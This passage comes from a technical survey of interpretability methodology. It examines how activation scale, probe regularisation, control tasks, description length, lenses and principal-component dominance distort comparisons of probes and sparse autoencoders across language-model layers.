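| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 93.0% |
| Layer 12 during training and at the end | 2.7% | 2.0% | 93.0% |

Differences between layers can't be the cause, because the problem was just as severe with two identical copies of one layer. Rescaling didn't help. Bypassing a random direction also left the figure between 1% and 3%, so the improvement comes specifically from bypassing the dominant direction. Many different groups of latents can add up to that direction, and each run finds a different group.

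The rest of the dictionary was much more stable. For layers 12 and 16, about 72% of all active latents recurred with or without the bypass. The bypass mainly changed which latents ranked highest, although it also lowered the error outside the first principal component from 0.35 to 0.27. A researcher who plots the layer profiles of a crosscoder's most important latents could therefore be plotting latents that the next run would not contain, even if the dictionary as a whole is fairly reproducible.

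## Whether probe accuracy can be compared across layers

Comparing layers looks simpler with probes than with sparse dictionaries, because a probe gives one score for a property the researcher chose in advance. Alain and Bengio likened probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many points in a network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) likened them instead to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials. If Hewitt and Liang are right, accuracy can differ between two layers only because the probe's settings suit one of them better.

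### What rescaling does to an ideal probe

The scale of the activations makes no difference to a linear probe that has no penalty on its weights and reaches its optimum. Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ turn each activation $h$ into $h' = Ah + c$. A probe with weights $W$ and bias $b$ then has an exact counterpart for the new activations:

$$W' = WA^{-1}, \qquad b' = b - WA^{-1}c, \qquad W'h' + b' = Wh + b.$$

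Multiplying all of a layer's vectors by eight, or standardising their coordinates, doesn't change the lowest possible loss, because another probe can then make any predictions that one could make before. This isn't guaranteed when each vector is divided by its own length, because the divisor changes from token to token.

Norm growth therefore can't produce a layer profile by itself if every probe is unpenalised and fully trained. Many sweeps violate one of these conditions, and with few examples the second can't hold. When a linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression can always lower its loss by making its weights larger, so it has no finite optimum and the result depends on when training stops.

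### A weight penalty in one dimension

Suppose a layer has a single coordinate $sx$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$ sets the scale. A probe with one weight $w$ predicts a label $y$, either +1 or −1, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - wsx)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

With $r = \mathbb{E}[xy]$, the best weight and the resulting prediction are

$$w = \frac{sr}{s^2 + \lambda}, \qquad wsx = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}\; r x.$$

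An L2 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies every prediction of a linear regression probe by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the scale of the activations. With $\lambda = 1$, this factor is 50% at $s = 1$ but 98% at $s = 8$, and activations in GPT-2 XL grow by roughly that much across layers. If $w$ is the probe's weight, substituting $v = ws$ turns the penalty $\lambda w^2$ into $(\lambda/s^2)v^2$, so a fixed coefficient $\lambda$ has the same effect as a coefficient of $\lambda/s^2$ on activations rescaled to $s = 1$. The same substitution works for logistic regression.

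Accuracy is nevertheless the same at both scales. The probe predicts +1 whenever $wsx$ is positive, and the penalty shrinks $wsx$ without changing its sign. This makes the probe less confident, which affects its cross-entropy loss.

Accuracy can suffer once the probe has to combine coordinates of different sizes. Suppose the two labels are equally common, one coordinate holds $y + n$, where $n$ is normally distributed noise with variance 1, and another holds $n/10$. An unpenalised probe can multiply the second coordinate by 10 and subtract it from the first, which recovers the label exactly. A penalty discourages that large weight. If the whole layer is $s$ times as long, the penalised probe's accuracy is

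$$\Phi\!\left(1 + \frac{0.01\,s^2}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy is 85% at $s = 1$ and 99% at $s = 8$. The two layers hold the same information in the same arrangement, but a researcher who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the later layer represents the property better.

### Training that stops early

Limited training can have a similar effect. In the one-coordinate example without a penalty, each gradient descent step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weight's remaining error by $1 - 2\eta s^2$. After 500 steps of size 0.001, the weight has covered 63% of the distance to its optimum at $s = 1$ and almost all of it at $s = 8$. At $s = 32$, the same step size makes the weight diverge.

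A real layer has many directions, and the same step size has to work for all of them. The direction with the most variance limits the step size, and the useful direction with the least variance determines how many steps the probe needs. If their variances differ by a factor of 10,000, plain gradient descent needs thousands of times as many steps to learn the low-variance direction as the high-variance one. In such a badly conditioned problem, a dominant first principal component can slow down a probe that doesn't use it.

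The Adam optimiser reduces this problem by scaling the step for each weight. Because it scales each weight separately, a weak direction that mixes many coordinates can still be slow to learn. A layer whose activation vectors have small norms also needs larger weights, which take Adam more steps to reach.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of six small models that process images and text, using simulated traffic scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. The variance of individual activation coordinates differed substantially between layers, which they thought could make training harder at some layers than at others. They therefore standardised each layer's activations with that layer's own means and standard deviations.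 They also tried several learning rates at each layer and kept the one that worked best on validation images.

Using identical training settings for every layer's probe is a sensible precaution, but the argument for it describes a possible problem without measuring its size. Identical settings also leave other differences between layers in place. In the vision part of each model, the probes received an average over image patches, while in the language part they received a similar average joined to the last token's vector. That extra vector could account for a jump in accuracy between the two parts.

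### Weights that mix the layers

Scale has misled researchers most clearly in an older method that trains one probe on all layers at once. The probe reads a weighted sum of the layers,

$$m = \sum_l \alpha_l\, h^{(l)},$$

and training adjusts the positive weights $\alpha_l$, which add up to 1, along with the probe. Researchers then took a large $\alpha_l$ to mean that layer $l$ holds much of the relevant information. But if one layer's vectors become ten times shorter, its weight has to be ten times as large relative to the others to contribute the same amount. The weights therefore depend on the units of each layer.

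*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz et al., 2021) showed that differences in vector length between layers had probably distorted a published result. An earlier study had found that XLNet, a 2019 language model, relied heavily on its embedding layer to work out which expressions refer to the same thing. But XLNet's embedding vectors are far shorter than those of any other layer, and the large weight on that layer could just compensate for their length. In BERT, a 2018 model, vector lengths were similar across layers, so comparing the layers' weights was less misleading.

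The paper suggests normalising the layers before mixing them, or probing each one separately. With separate probes, XLNet's scores started low at the embedding layer and peaked later. They were still concentrated in earlier layers than BERT's, but the old method had exaggerated this tendency.

### How much scale matters for separate probes

Recent measurements suggest that the scale of activations has much less effect when each layer has its own probe. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One probe read the raw activation, another read the activation divided by its own length, and a third read only the length. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the first two differed in accuracy by at most 0.9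 percentage points. The third was 45% to 58% accurate, which is close to chance.

The curves for raw and normalised activations also nearly overlapped across the layers. Normalised activations have the same length at every layer, so norm growth can't have changed the shape of the raw curves much.

For most of these models, the match is expected in theory. Three-quarters of the way through the Llama and Qwen models, the norm of the last prompt token's vector typically varied by only 6% to 9% around its mean. Dividing each vector by its own norm was therefore almost the same as dividing them all by one number, which makes no difference to an ideal probe. Gemma 2 9B is a harder test because its norms varied by 53%, but the gap was still below one point.

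However, both kinds of probe did badly on Gemma. They identified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews with 71% to 72% accuracy, whereas probes on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 89%. Gemma is much larger, so it seems unlikely that it represents sentiment so much less clearly. The shared recipe may suit Gemma's activations poorly for some reason other than their length, such as how their variance is distributed.

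In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the penalty. They trained probes to predict gorillas' sex and age from the layers of an image transformer that recognises individual gorillas. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In the second half of the network, varying the penalty changed AUROC by only 0.008 on average. It had a visible effect only in the earliest layers, where a strong penalty lowered scores that were already weak. A strong penalty therefore makes the rise in AUROC with depth look steeper than a lighter one would.

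The type of probe mattered far more. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.91 for sex, but a simpler probe that used the difference between the average male and female activations reached 0.77.

These results come from a dataset of about 45,000 images, with 768 coordinates per activation. A penalty has much less influence with that much data than in a benchmark that gives the probe 8 to 16 examples per label. AUROC also depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so a penalty that merely shrinks all the scores doesn't change it.

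With plenty of data, activation scale and regularisation probably change a probe's score by about one point in the later layers. That is too little to produce a large rise in score with depth, but enough to change which of several similar layers scores highest. Sweeps with little data, and the earliest layers of any sweep, need a direct check, such as repeating the sweep with standardised activations and a different penalty.

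### Control tasks

Even a perfectly trained probe's score may have little to do with the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang studied this in ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. They then created a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

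They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for a linear probe, including its results on a recurrent layer with random weights placed above ELMo's trained embeddings.

| Representation | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
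| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 beats layer 2 by 0.6 points on accuracy but trails it by 5.4 points on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1 because it is closer to the embeddings. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe on layer 1 can get many answers right without using any grammatical analysis the model has done. Layer 2 also looks hardly better than random weights when judged by accuracy alone.

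Selectivity depends on the probe's settings too. Restricting the linear probe to ten dimensions raised its selectivity on layer 1 from 26.0 to 33.0, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. That increase was larger than the difference in selectivity between layers 1 and 2. Layer 2 also wasn't more selective in every test. When linear-style probes predicted which word each word depends on grammatically, selectivity was 6.7 for layer 1 and 6.2 for layer 2.

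*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random tags make the probe solely responsible for success on a control task. Each word always gets the same tag, and the activations encode the word. Control accuracy therefore partly measures how easily a probe can read word identity from a layer, which is a property of the layer. On this reading, selectivity is still useful for comparing how readable two properties are.

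*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects limits on the probe. It recommends the best-performing probe available, however complex, because that gives the tightest estimate of the information in a representation. This is reasonable for estimating total information, but it makes layers hard to tell apart. The layers of a standard language model almost always hold the same information about the input, so a perfect probe with access to all token positions would score the same at every layer. Comparing accuracy across layers is informative only because probes have limits, so the researcher has to state them.

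### Description length

A probe's score can take into account how much data or complexity the probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a problem of sending labels. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well lets her send fewer bits, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

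Their simpler method, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first $n_1$ labels without any prediction, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j \ge 2}\; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_m \mid h_m)},$$

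where $B_j$ is the $j$-th block, $h_m$ and $y_m$ are the activation and label of example $m$, and $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$.

In a dataset of 1,000 examples with two possible labels, encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits at any layer. If a probe trained on those 100 examples can be used to encode each remaining label in 0.2 bits at layer A and 0.6 bits at layer B, the total description lengths are 280 and 640 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 examples might still reach the same accuracy at both layers, but the shorter description length at layer A shows that the property is easier to learn there.

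The other method, the variational code, trains a probe whose weights are probability distributions. It adds the number of bits needed to describe those weights to the number needed to describe the labels, so a layer scores better when a simple probe is enough.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo. The table shows the online code's results, in thousands of bits, for parts of speech and for the control task.

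| Layer | Accuracy | Description length | Control task | Control divided by real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7 | 173 | 302 | 1.7 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 96 | 515 | 5.4 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 115 | 717 | 6.2 |

Layers 1 and 2 had nearly the same probe accuracy, and which one scored higher depended on the random seed. Layer 1 was ahead with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%), and layer 2 was ahead with another (97.48% to 97.38%). Their description lengths were well separated, and layer 1 ranked first on that measure with every seed.

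This result differs from the selectivity result, which favoured layer 2, mainly because the two studies measure different things. Parts of speech are easier to learn from layer 1 overall, but layer 2 has the larger advantage over a control task that needs only word identity. The last column of the table, which compares the real task with the control task, also favours layer 2. A researcher who asks which layer "encodes part of speech best" has to decide which of these meanings they intend before choosing a score.

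Description length is more stable than accuracy, but it still depends on some choices, including which code is used to compute it. Voita and Titov also tested seven tasks with a different type of probe. For recognising names and classifying relations between words, layer 1 did best under the variational code, while layer 2 did slightly better under the online code. They also checked description length across ten probe settings, but these varied the probe's depth and width, not the scale of the activations. The activations still need to be rescaled before probing, because the online code trains its earliest probes on very little data, where scale and stopping rules matter most.

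### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a definition that makes the probe's limits explicit. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone without the key can't use it. The theory therefore measures information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors. Write $\ell(h)$ for the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach when it sees the activation $h$, and $\ell(\varnothing)$ for the lowest it can reach without any input. The activation's usable information about the label is the difference:

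$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h) = \ell(\varnothing) - \ell(h).$$

With base-2 logarithms, usable information is measured in bits, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes as a useful common scale for many kinds of comparison. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have a lot of total information about a label but little usable information if it encodes the label in a very nonlinear way.

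Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. Together they determine the label, so they hold one bit of information about it. A linear probe can't do better than guessing, so the information usable by the probe is zero. If the next layer computes the product and stores it in its own coordinate, the usable information rises to one bit, because the model has done a computation that the linear probe couldn't do.

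Under this definition, whether identical settings provide the same test also depends on the family of probes. The family of all linear probes can make the same predictions from a layer as from a rescaled copy of it. If the probes' weights are limited, however, the same limit allows stronger predictions when the activations are larger, so identical settings provide different tests for layers whose activations differ in scale.

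### Information beyond the words themselves

Usable information leads to a more direct way of dealing with word identity than a control task. Researchers often subtract the accuracy of a probe on the word embeddings from the accuracy of a probe on a later layer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, argue that this can miss what the layer contributes. They instead measure how much the layer $h$ helps a probe that already has the embedding $B$:

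$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \mid B) = \ell(B) - \ell(B, h).$$

Suppose a label holds one bit of information. A probe can get 0.8 bits from the embedding alone, 0.7 bits from a deep layer alone, and the full bit from both together. Subtracting the embedding's result from the layer's gives −0.1 bits, which suggests that the deep layer is worse than the embedding. Conditional probing gives 0.2 bits, because the layer adds information from the context that the embedding lacks.

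With this method, Hewitt and colleagues found that properties such as part of speech remained accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. Part of the apparent decline in accessibility with depth occurred because word identity became harder to decode.

Conditional probes are sensitive to scale, as other probes are. If a researcher concatenates the embedding with a layer whose vectors have a much larger norm and penalises all weights equally, the penalty falls mainly on the embedding's weights. The probe may then use too little of the embedding, and the researcher may credit the layer with information that the embedding already contained. Rescaling the two parts separately avoids this.

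### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes identical treatment as far as it can go. It has no trained probe at all. A language model makes its prediction by normalising the final residual stream and multiplying it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every vocabulary item a score. The logit lens applies this same step to every earlier layer:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{Norm}(h^{(l)})\right).$$

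The logit lens fails because it assumes that every layer represents the next word in the same directions as the last layer. Training can't favour any layer here, and norm growth causes no problem because the normalisation removes the vector's length.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption is often wrong. On a sample text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from 2021. Anyone who relied on the logit lens could conclude that the model starts forming a prediction about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The method also failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM, a model from 2022. Belrose and colleagues attribute these failures to representational drift, a gradual change in how the layers represent features.

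The tuned lens, with which Lawson and colleagues tried to align layers, corrects for drift with a separate linear map and bias for each layer:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{Norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\right).$$

The tuned lens's predictions had substantially lower perplexity than those of the logit lens and improved smoothly from layer to layer. In GPT-Neo, it produced interpretable predictions in layers where the logit lens had produced none. The logit lens's predictions therefore became interpretable only in later layers because it read every layer in the same way.

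The correction makes the result depend again on what each map learns, a problem the logit lens avoided. At the embedding layer, for instance, a linear map could learn which word usually follows another, even if the model hasn't yet computed that prediction. Belrose and colleagues have some evidence that the result isn't purely an artifact of the maps, since the features that most influenced the tuned lens also influenced the model's own output. That makes the tuned lens the better guide to when a prediction becomes available, while the logit lens shows when it reaches its final form.

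### Choosing and using the best layer

Some apparent differences between layers come from the software. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes a pitfall in the GPT-NeoX architecture, which the Pythia models use. A standard option returns a list of the model's hidden states, containing the residual stream before each block and a last entry that has already passed through the model's final normalisation. For a 12-layer model, the list has 13 entries, but none of them is the raw output of the last block.

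A researcher who plots activation norms from this list will see a sudden change at the end that didn't happen in the residual stream. The last layer's activations will also be on a different scale from those in the stream, which matters for a probe with a weight penalty. The problem is worse in experiments that combine probing with intervention, because the researcher may train a probe on the normalised vector and then edit the unnormalised one. Jiang avoids this by capturing the stream directly after each block, before any final normalisation.

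Jiang also warns against giving much weight to the "best" layer when several probes have reached nearly perfect accuracy. The choice then depends on how the software breaks ties. If the researcher later edits the model at that layer, the tie-break also affects the size of the measured effect.

Standardisation can also produce a probe direction along which the activations barely vary. To express a standardised probe's weights in raw units, the researcher divides each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary. Jiang fine-tuned a version of Mamba, a non-transformer language model, to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In that model, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing the probe's direction had almost no effect on the model, but removing a larger group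 of directions that encoded the answer ruined its performance.

Even a reliable peak in probe accuracy doesn't identify the layer that matters most in the model. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, the layer where a probe could read the answer most accurately was different from the layer where deleting the answer did the most damage.

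## Whether reconstruction scores mean the same at every layer

A sparse dictionary has no labels to predict, so researchers mostly judge it by how well it reconstructs the activations. They report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), or one minus it, using the same formula at every layer. But *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) cautions against comparing normalised error between dictionaries whose inputs have different distributions. Its warning concerns dictionaries that read several layers at once, though two single layers can also differ a great deal. The share of variance along the first principal component (PC1) matters most. Massive activations, which are a few enormous values at certain tokens, can push that share above 99%.

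### Splitting the error along the first component

Delisle and Tan separate the error along PC1 from the error in all other directions. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error and $v$ the unit vector along PC1. The two parts of the error are at right angles, so

$$\|e\|^2 = (v^\top e)^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2.$$

The variance splits the same way. If the layer's total variance is $V$, then $w_1 V$ lies along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ lies outside it. Dividing each part of the error by its own share of the variance gives

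$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\frac{\mathbb{E}(v^\top e)^2}{w_1 V} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2}{(1-w_1)V} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

When PC1 dominates the variance, it also dominates the training loss, so the SAE learns to rebuild it almost perfectly. The PC1 term then nearly vanishes, leaving

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

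Delisle and Tan checked this at a middle layer of nine models and found it accurate to within 0.2%. Five of the nine are in the table.

| Model | PC1 share | Variance explained | Content variance missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
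| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen dictionary has the highest variance explained of the five and misses the most content.

### A layer profile that comes from PC1 alone

The same thing can happen between layers of one model. In Pythia 1.4B, PC1 holds 93.8% of the variance at layer 3, 93.0% at layer 12 and 11.1% at the final layer, 23. Delisle and Tan give a content FVU only for layer 12, where it was about 0.23 in their main experiment, so this example assumes 0.20 at all three layers. The SAEs would then explain 98.8%, 98.6% and 82.2% of the variance. The final layer would look far harder to reconstruct, even though each SAE missed a fifth of the content.

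This calculation assumes that the SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly. That assumption is least safe at layer 23, where PC1 is one direction among many and training gives it no special priority, but it also matters least there. If the SAE also missed 20% of the variance along PC1, variance explained would only drop from 82.2% to 80%. At layer 12, missing just 1% of the variance along PC1 would raise the total error from 1.4% to 2.3%, but the measured errors along PC1 in the middle layers were much smaller than 1%.

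For Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan measured the PC1 share at every layer. Their SAEs for layer 6 missed 14.9% of the content. If an SAE missed 15% at every layer, the scores would be:

| Layer | PC1 share | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 21.0% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| 9 | 78.1% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 45.4% | 91.8% |
| 11 | 64.0% | 94.6% |

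These numbers rise steeply with depth, stay high through the middle layers and fall towards the end. A researcher could easily take this pattern for a finding about where the model's representations are simplest. A sudden rise in the PC1 share could also explain the jump at layer 11 of SmolLM2-135M, but this has not been tested.

### Released dictionaries that change places

Real dictionaries show the reversal too. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, three with about 16,000 latents have a similar number of active latents:

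| Layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 114 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| 21 | 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
| 35 | 122 | 0.251 | 0.263 |

Layer 21 has the lowest total error but the highest content error, even though its SAE uses the most latents. The ratio between its two scores implies a PC1 share of only about 36%, so the two scores can rank layers differently even when PC1 is not extremely dominant.

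For Qwen-Scope's SAEs on Qwen3 8B, the ranking of layers by reconstruction error depends on fewer than 1% of the tokens. With 50 active latents, the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 1.02 at layer 7, 0.23 at layer 18 and 0.07 at layer 30. After Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms, the figures became 0.24, 0.33 and 0.28, which moved layer 7 from worst to best. Because of the Qwen team's filtering, the layer 7 SAE had never learned to reconstruct the tokens that raised its FVU so much.

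Reconstruction scores also depend on the length of the test passages. For a released SAE at layer 6 of Pythia 160M, total FVU rose from 0.024 on 128-token passages to 0.063 on 512-token passages and 0.119 on 2,049-token passages. Its content FVU changed little, from 0.194 to 0.178. Massive activations occur mainly at the start of a passage, so longer passages contain proportionally fewer of them, and the PC1 share fell from 88% to 33%. Anyone comparing an SAE at one layer with a published figure for another therefore needs to know the passage length used for each.

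Across all the released dictionaries that Delisle and Tan tested, the median ratio of content to total FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was 1.49 for the Pythia SAE, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope without filtering. A low median for a suite doesn't mean that the ratio is low at every layer, as layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B shows.

### Why the most important latents differ between runs

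A dominant component also distorts comparisons of individual latents. Researchers often rank the importance of latents by how much the model's loss rises when each one is set to zero. In five of Delisle and Tan's models, about half of all latents had a match in a run with a different seed, but only 4% to 13% of the 50 most important latents did.

Suppose, for example, that a token has a component of length 10 along PC1. One latent pointing along PC1 can reconstruct it with a value of 10. Two latents that point 60 degrees away from PC1, on opposite sides, can also reconstruct it if each has a value of 10. Each contributes 5 along PC1 and 8.7 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. Another run can learn a pair whose sideways direction is perpendicular to the first pair's. Latents from the two runs then have a cosine similarity of 0.25, below the 0.7 that counts as a match, but both pairs reconstruct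 the component exactly. TopK penalizes none of these solutions as long as the number of active latents stays within $k$.

Setting one latent of the pair to zero removes half the PC1 component and exposes a sideways error of 8.7, which is why the latent looks important. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 latent's contribution. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss.

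An L1 penalty should fix the problem, since the pair needs a total value of 20 where a single aligned latent needs 10. Adding this penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because L0 and content FVU changed by less than 1%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reached a related conclusion about SAE latents in general. Unstable latents tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur from run to run, although each run divides those subspaces into latents differently. They also found that unstable latents have little individual effect on the model. Delisle and Tan similarly found that, over the whole dictionary, more important latents recur slightly more often. Their result for the latents that rebuild PC1 seems to contradict this pattern,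 but those latents are only about 1% of a dictionary.

The remedy they propose is to bypass PC1, as in their crosscoder experiment: they train the SAE on activations without it and add it back to the reconstruction. The effect on Pythia 1.4B varied with depth:

| Layer | PC1 share | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, bypass | All latents shared, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.8% | 14% | 68% | 30% |
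| 12 | 93.0% | 8% | 92% | 63% |
| 23 | 11.1% | 96% | 92% | 65% |

With bypass, layer 12 is as reproducible as layer 23, although a researcher looking only at the standard SAEs might conclude that the model's important features become well defined only at the end. Layer 3 is still less reproducible, and bypass lowered its dictionary-wide sharing from 30% to 23%, so something other than PC1 must make that layer's latents less stable. These figures come from only two seeds per layer.

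How researchers measure importance also contributes. When Delisle and Tan replaced each of a latent's active values with another of its active values instead of zero, the standard GPT-2 SAEs shared 83% of their top 50 latents. In Pythia 1.4B, the standard SAEs still shared only 27.5%, compared with 95.5% for the SAEs with bypass.

### Comparing the remedies

Bypass improved the dictionaries themselves, though usually only slightly. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 1% to 5% in the other eight models. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions near PC1, and bypass freed those latents for other content. The comparison slightly favours bypass because it passes on one extra number per token. When Delisle and Tan removed one latent to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

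Bypass doesn't fix the score, however. It restores PC1 exactly, so total FVU stays tiny, going from 0.0044 to 0.0043 in GPT-2. A researcher still has to report content FVU, which requires no retraining and works for any existing dictionary.

Leaving out the first token of each passage is simpler, but its effect depends on the model. The table shows the factor $1/(1-w_1)$, calculated from the PC1 shares that Delisle and Tan measured with and without that token.

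| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 1.03 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 23 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 770 | 310 |

This fixes the score in GPT-2 and Llama, but Qwen's total FVU would still understate the content error about 300 times.

Dividing each activation by its own length works if the researcher also measures error on the normalised activations. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio of content to total FVU was 1.03 on the normalised activations and 10.9 after restoring the original lengths. Whitening matches bypass on content error in Qwen but raises total error.

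Content FVU is the best of these options for comparing layers, and the Pythia 160M measurements suggest that removing one component is enough. After PC1, the next component accounts for 5% to 15% of the remaining variance at every layer, so no second direction dominates. Removing up to 50 components from layer 6 didn't make the top latents consistently more reproducible than removing one or two.

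Applying bypass at every layer is also an identical setting that affects layers differently. In Pythia 1.4B, it sets aside 94% of the variance at layer 3 and 11% at layer 23. At the last layer, PC1 may be ordinary content that the SAE ought to learn, and the top latents there were slightly less reproducible with bypass. Researchers could instead report total FVU, content FVU and the PC1 share together, and train without bypass where the share is low.

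Tuning L0 or width won't solve the problem either. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that changing them neither removed the latents aligned with top principal components nor added significantly more.

### What the model does with the first component

The name "content FVU" implies that PC1 has no content, which is only partly true. PC1 does seem to contribute nothing to identifying what a text is about. When Delisle and Tan removed it from the full activations, the accuracy of probes on four text classification tasks changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models they tested.

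But both models depend on PC1. Replacing each token's PC1 value with the overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen2.5 7B. Using the average for the token's position instead returned Llama's loss to 2.60, so Llama's PC1 is almost entirely a function of position. Qwen's loss fell only to 4.44. An SAE that failed to reconstruct PC1 in Qwen would badly misrepresent the model, and content FVU alone wouldn't reveal the error.

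The evidence has other limits. Most of the SAEs read a single middle layer, and Delisle and Tan trained them on five million tokens, a small fraction of what the large suites use. In the two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred without correction, and bypass reduced the content error by only about 1%.

### Whether the rise in loss is fairer

If variance gives PC1 too much weight and content FVU gives it none, the rise in the model's loss when the reconstruction is inserted seems like a natural compromise, because it weights each direction by its effect on the prediction. It can also expose a poor reconstruction that explains most of the variance. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, describes an SAE with eight active latents at layer 12 of Pythia 410M that explained 96% of the variance but raised the loss by about 76% when its output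 was inserted.

The log's other measurements imply that PC1 held about 92% of that layer's variance, which helps explain the gap. If the SAE rebuilt PC1 perfectly, the 4% it missed was about half of the variance outside PC1. Undertraining probably made the loss worse, because the SAE saw only 10 million tokens and just 12% of its latents ever activated. In a smaller model, training for five times as long halved the rise in loss, from 66% to 33%.

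Between layers, though, the rise in loss combines the size of an error with the model's sensitivity to it. For a small error $\delta$ at layer $l$,

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g^\top J_l\,\delta, \qquad J_l = \prod_{m>l}\left(I + \frac{\partial F_m}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the final residual stream and $F_m$ is what layer $m$ adds to the stream. The product applies the earliest of the later layers first. Each identity matrix $I$ carries the error forward unchanged, and each derivative describes how a later layer reacts to it. After the last layer, no such factors remain and the error goes straight into the prediction.

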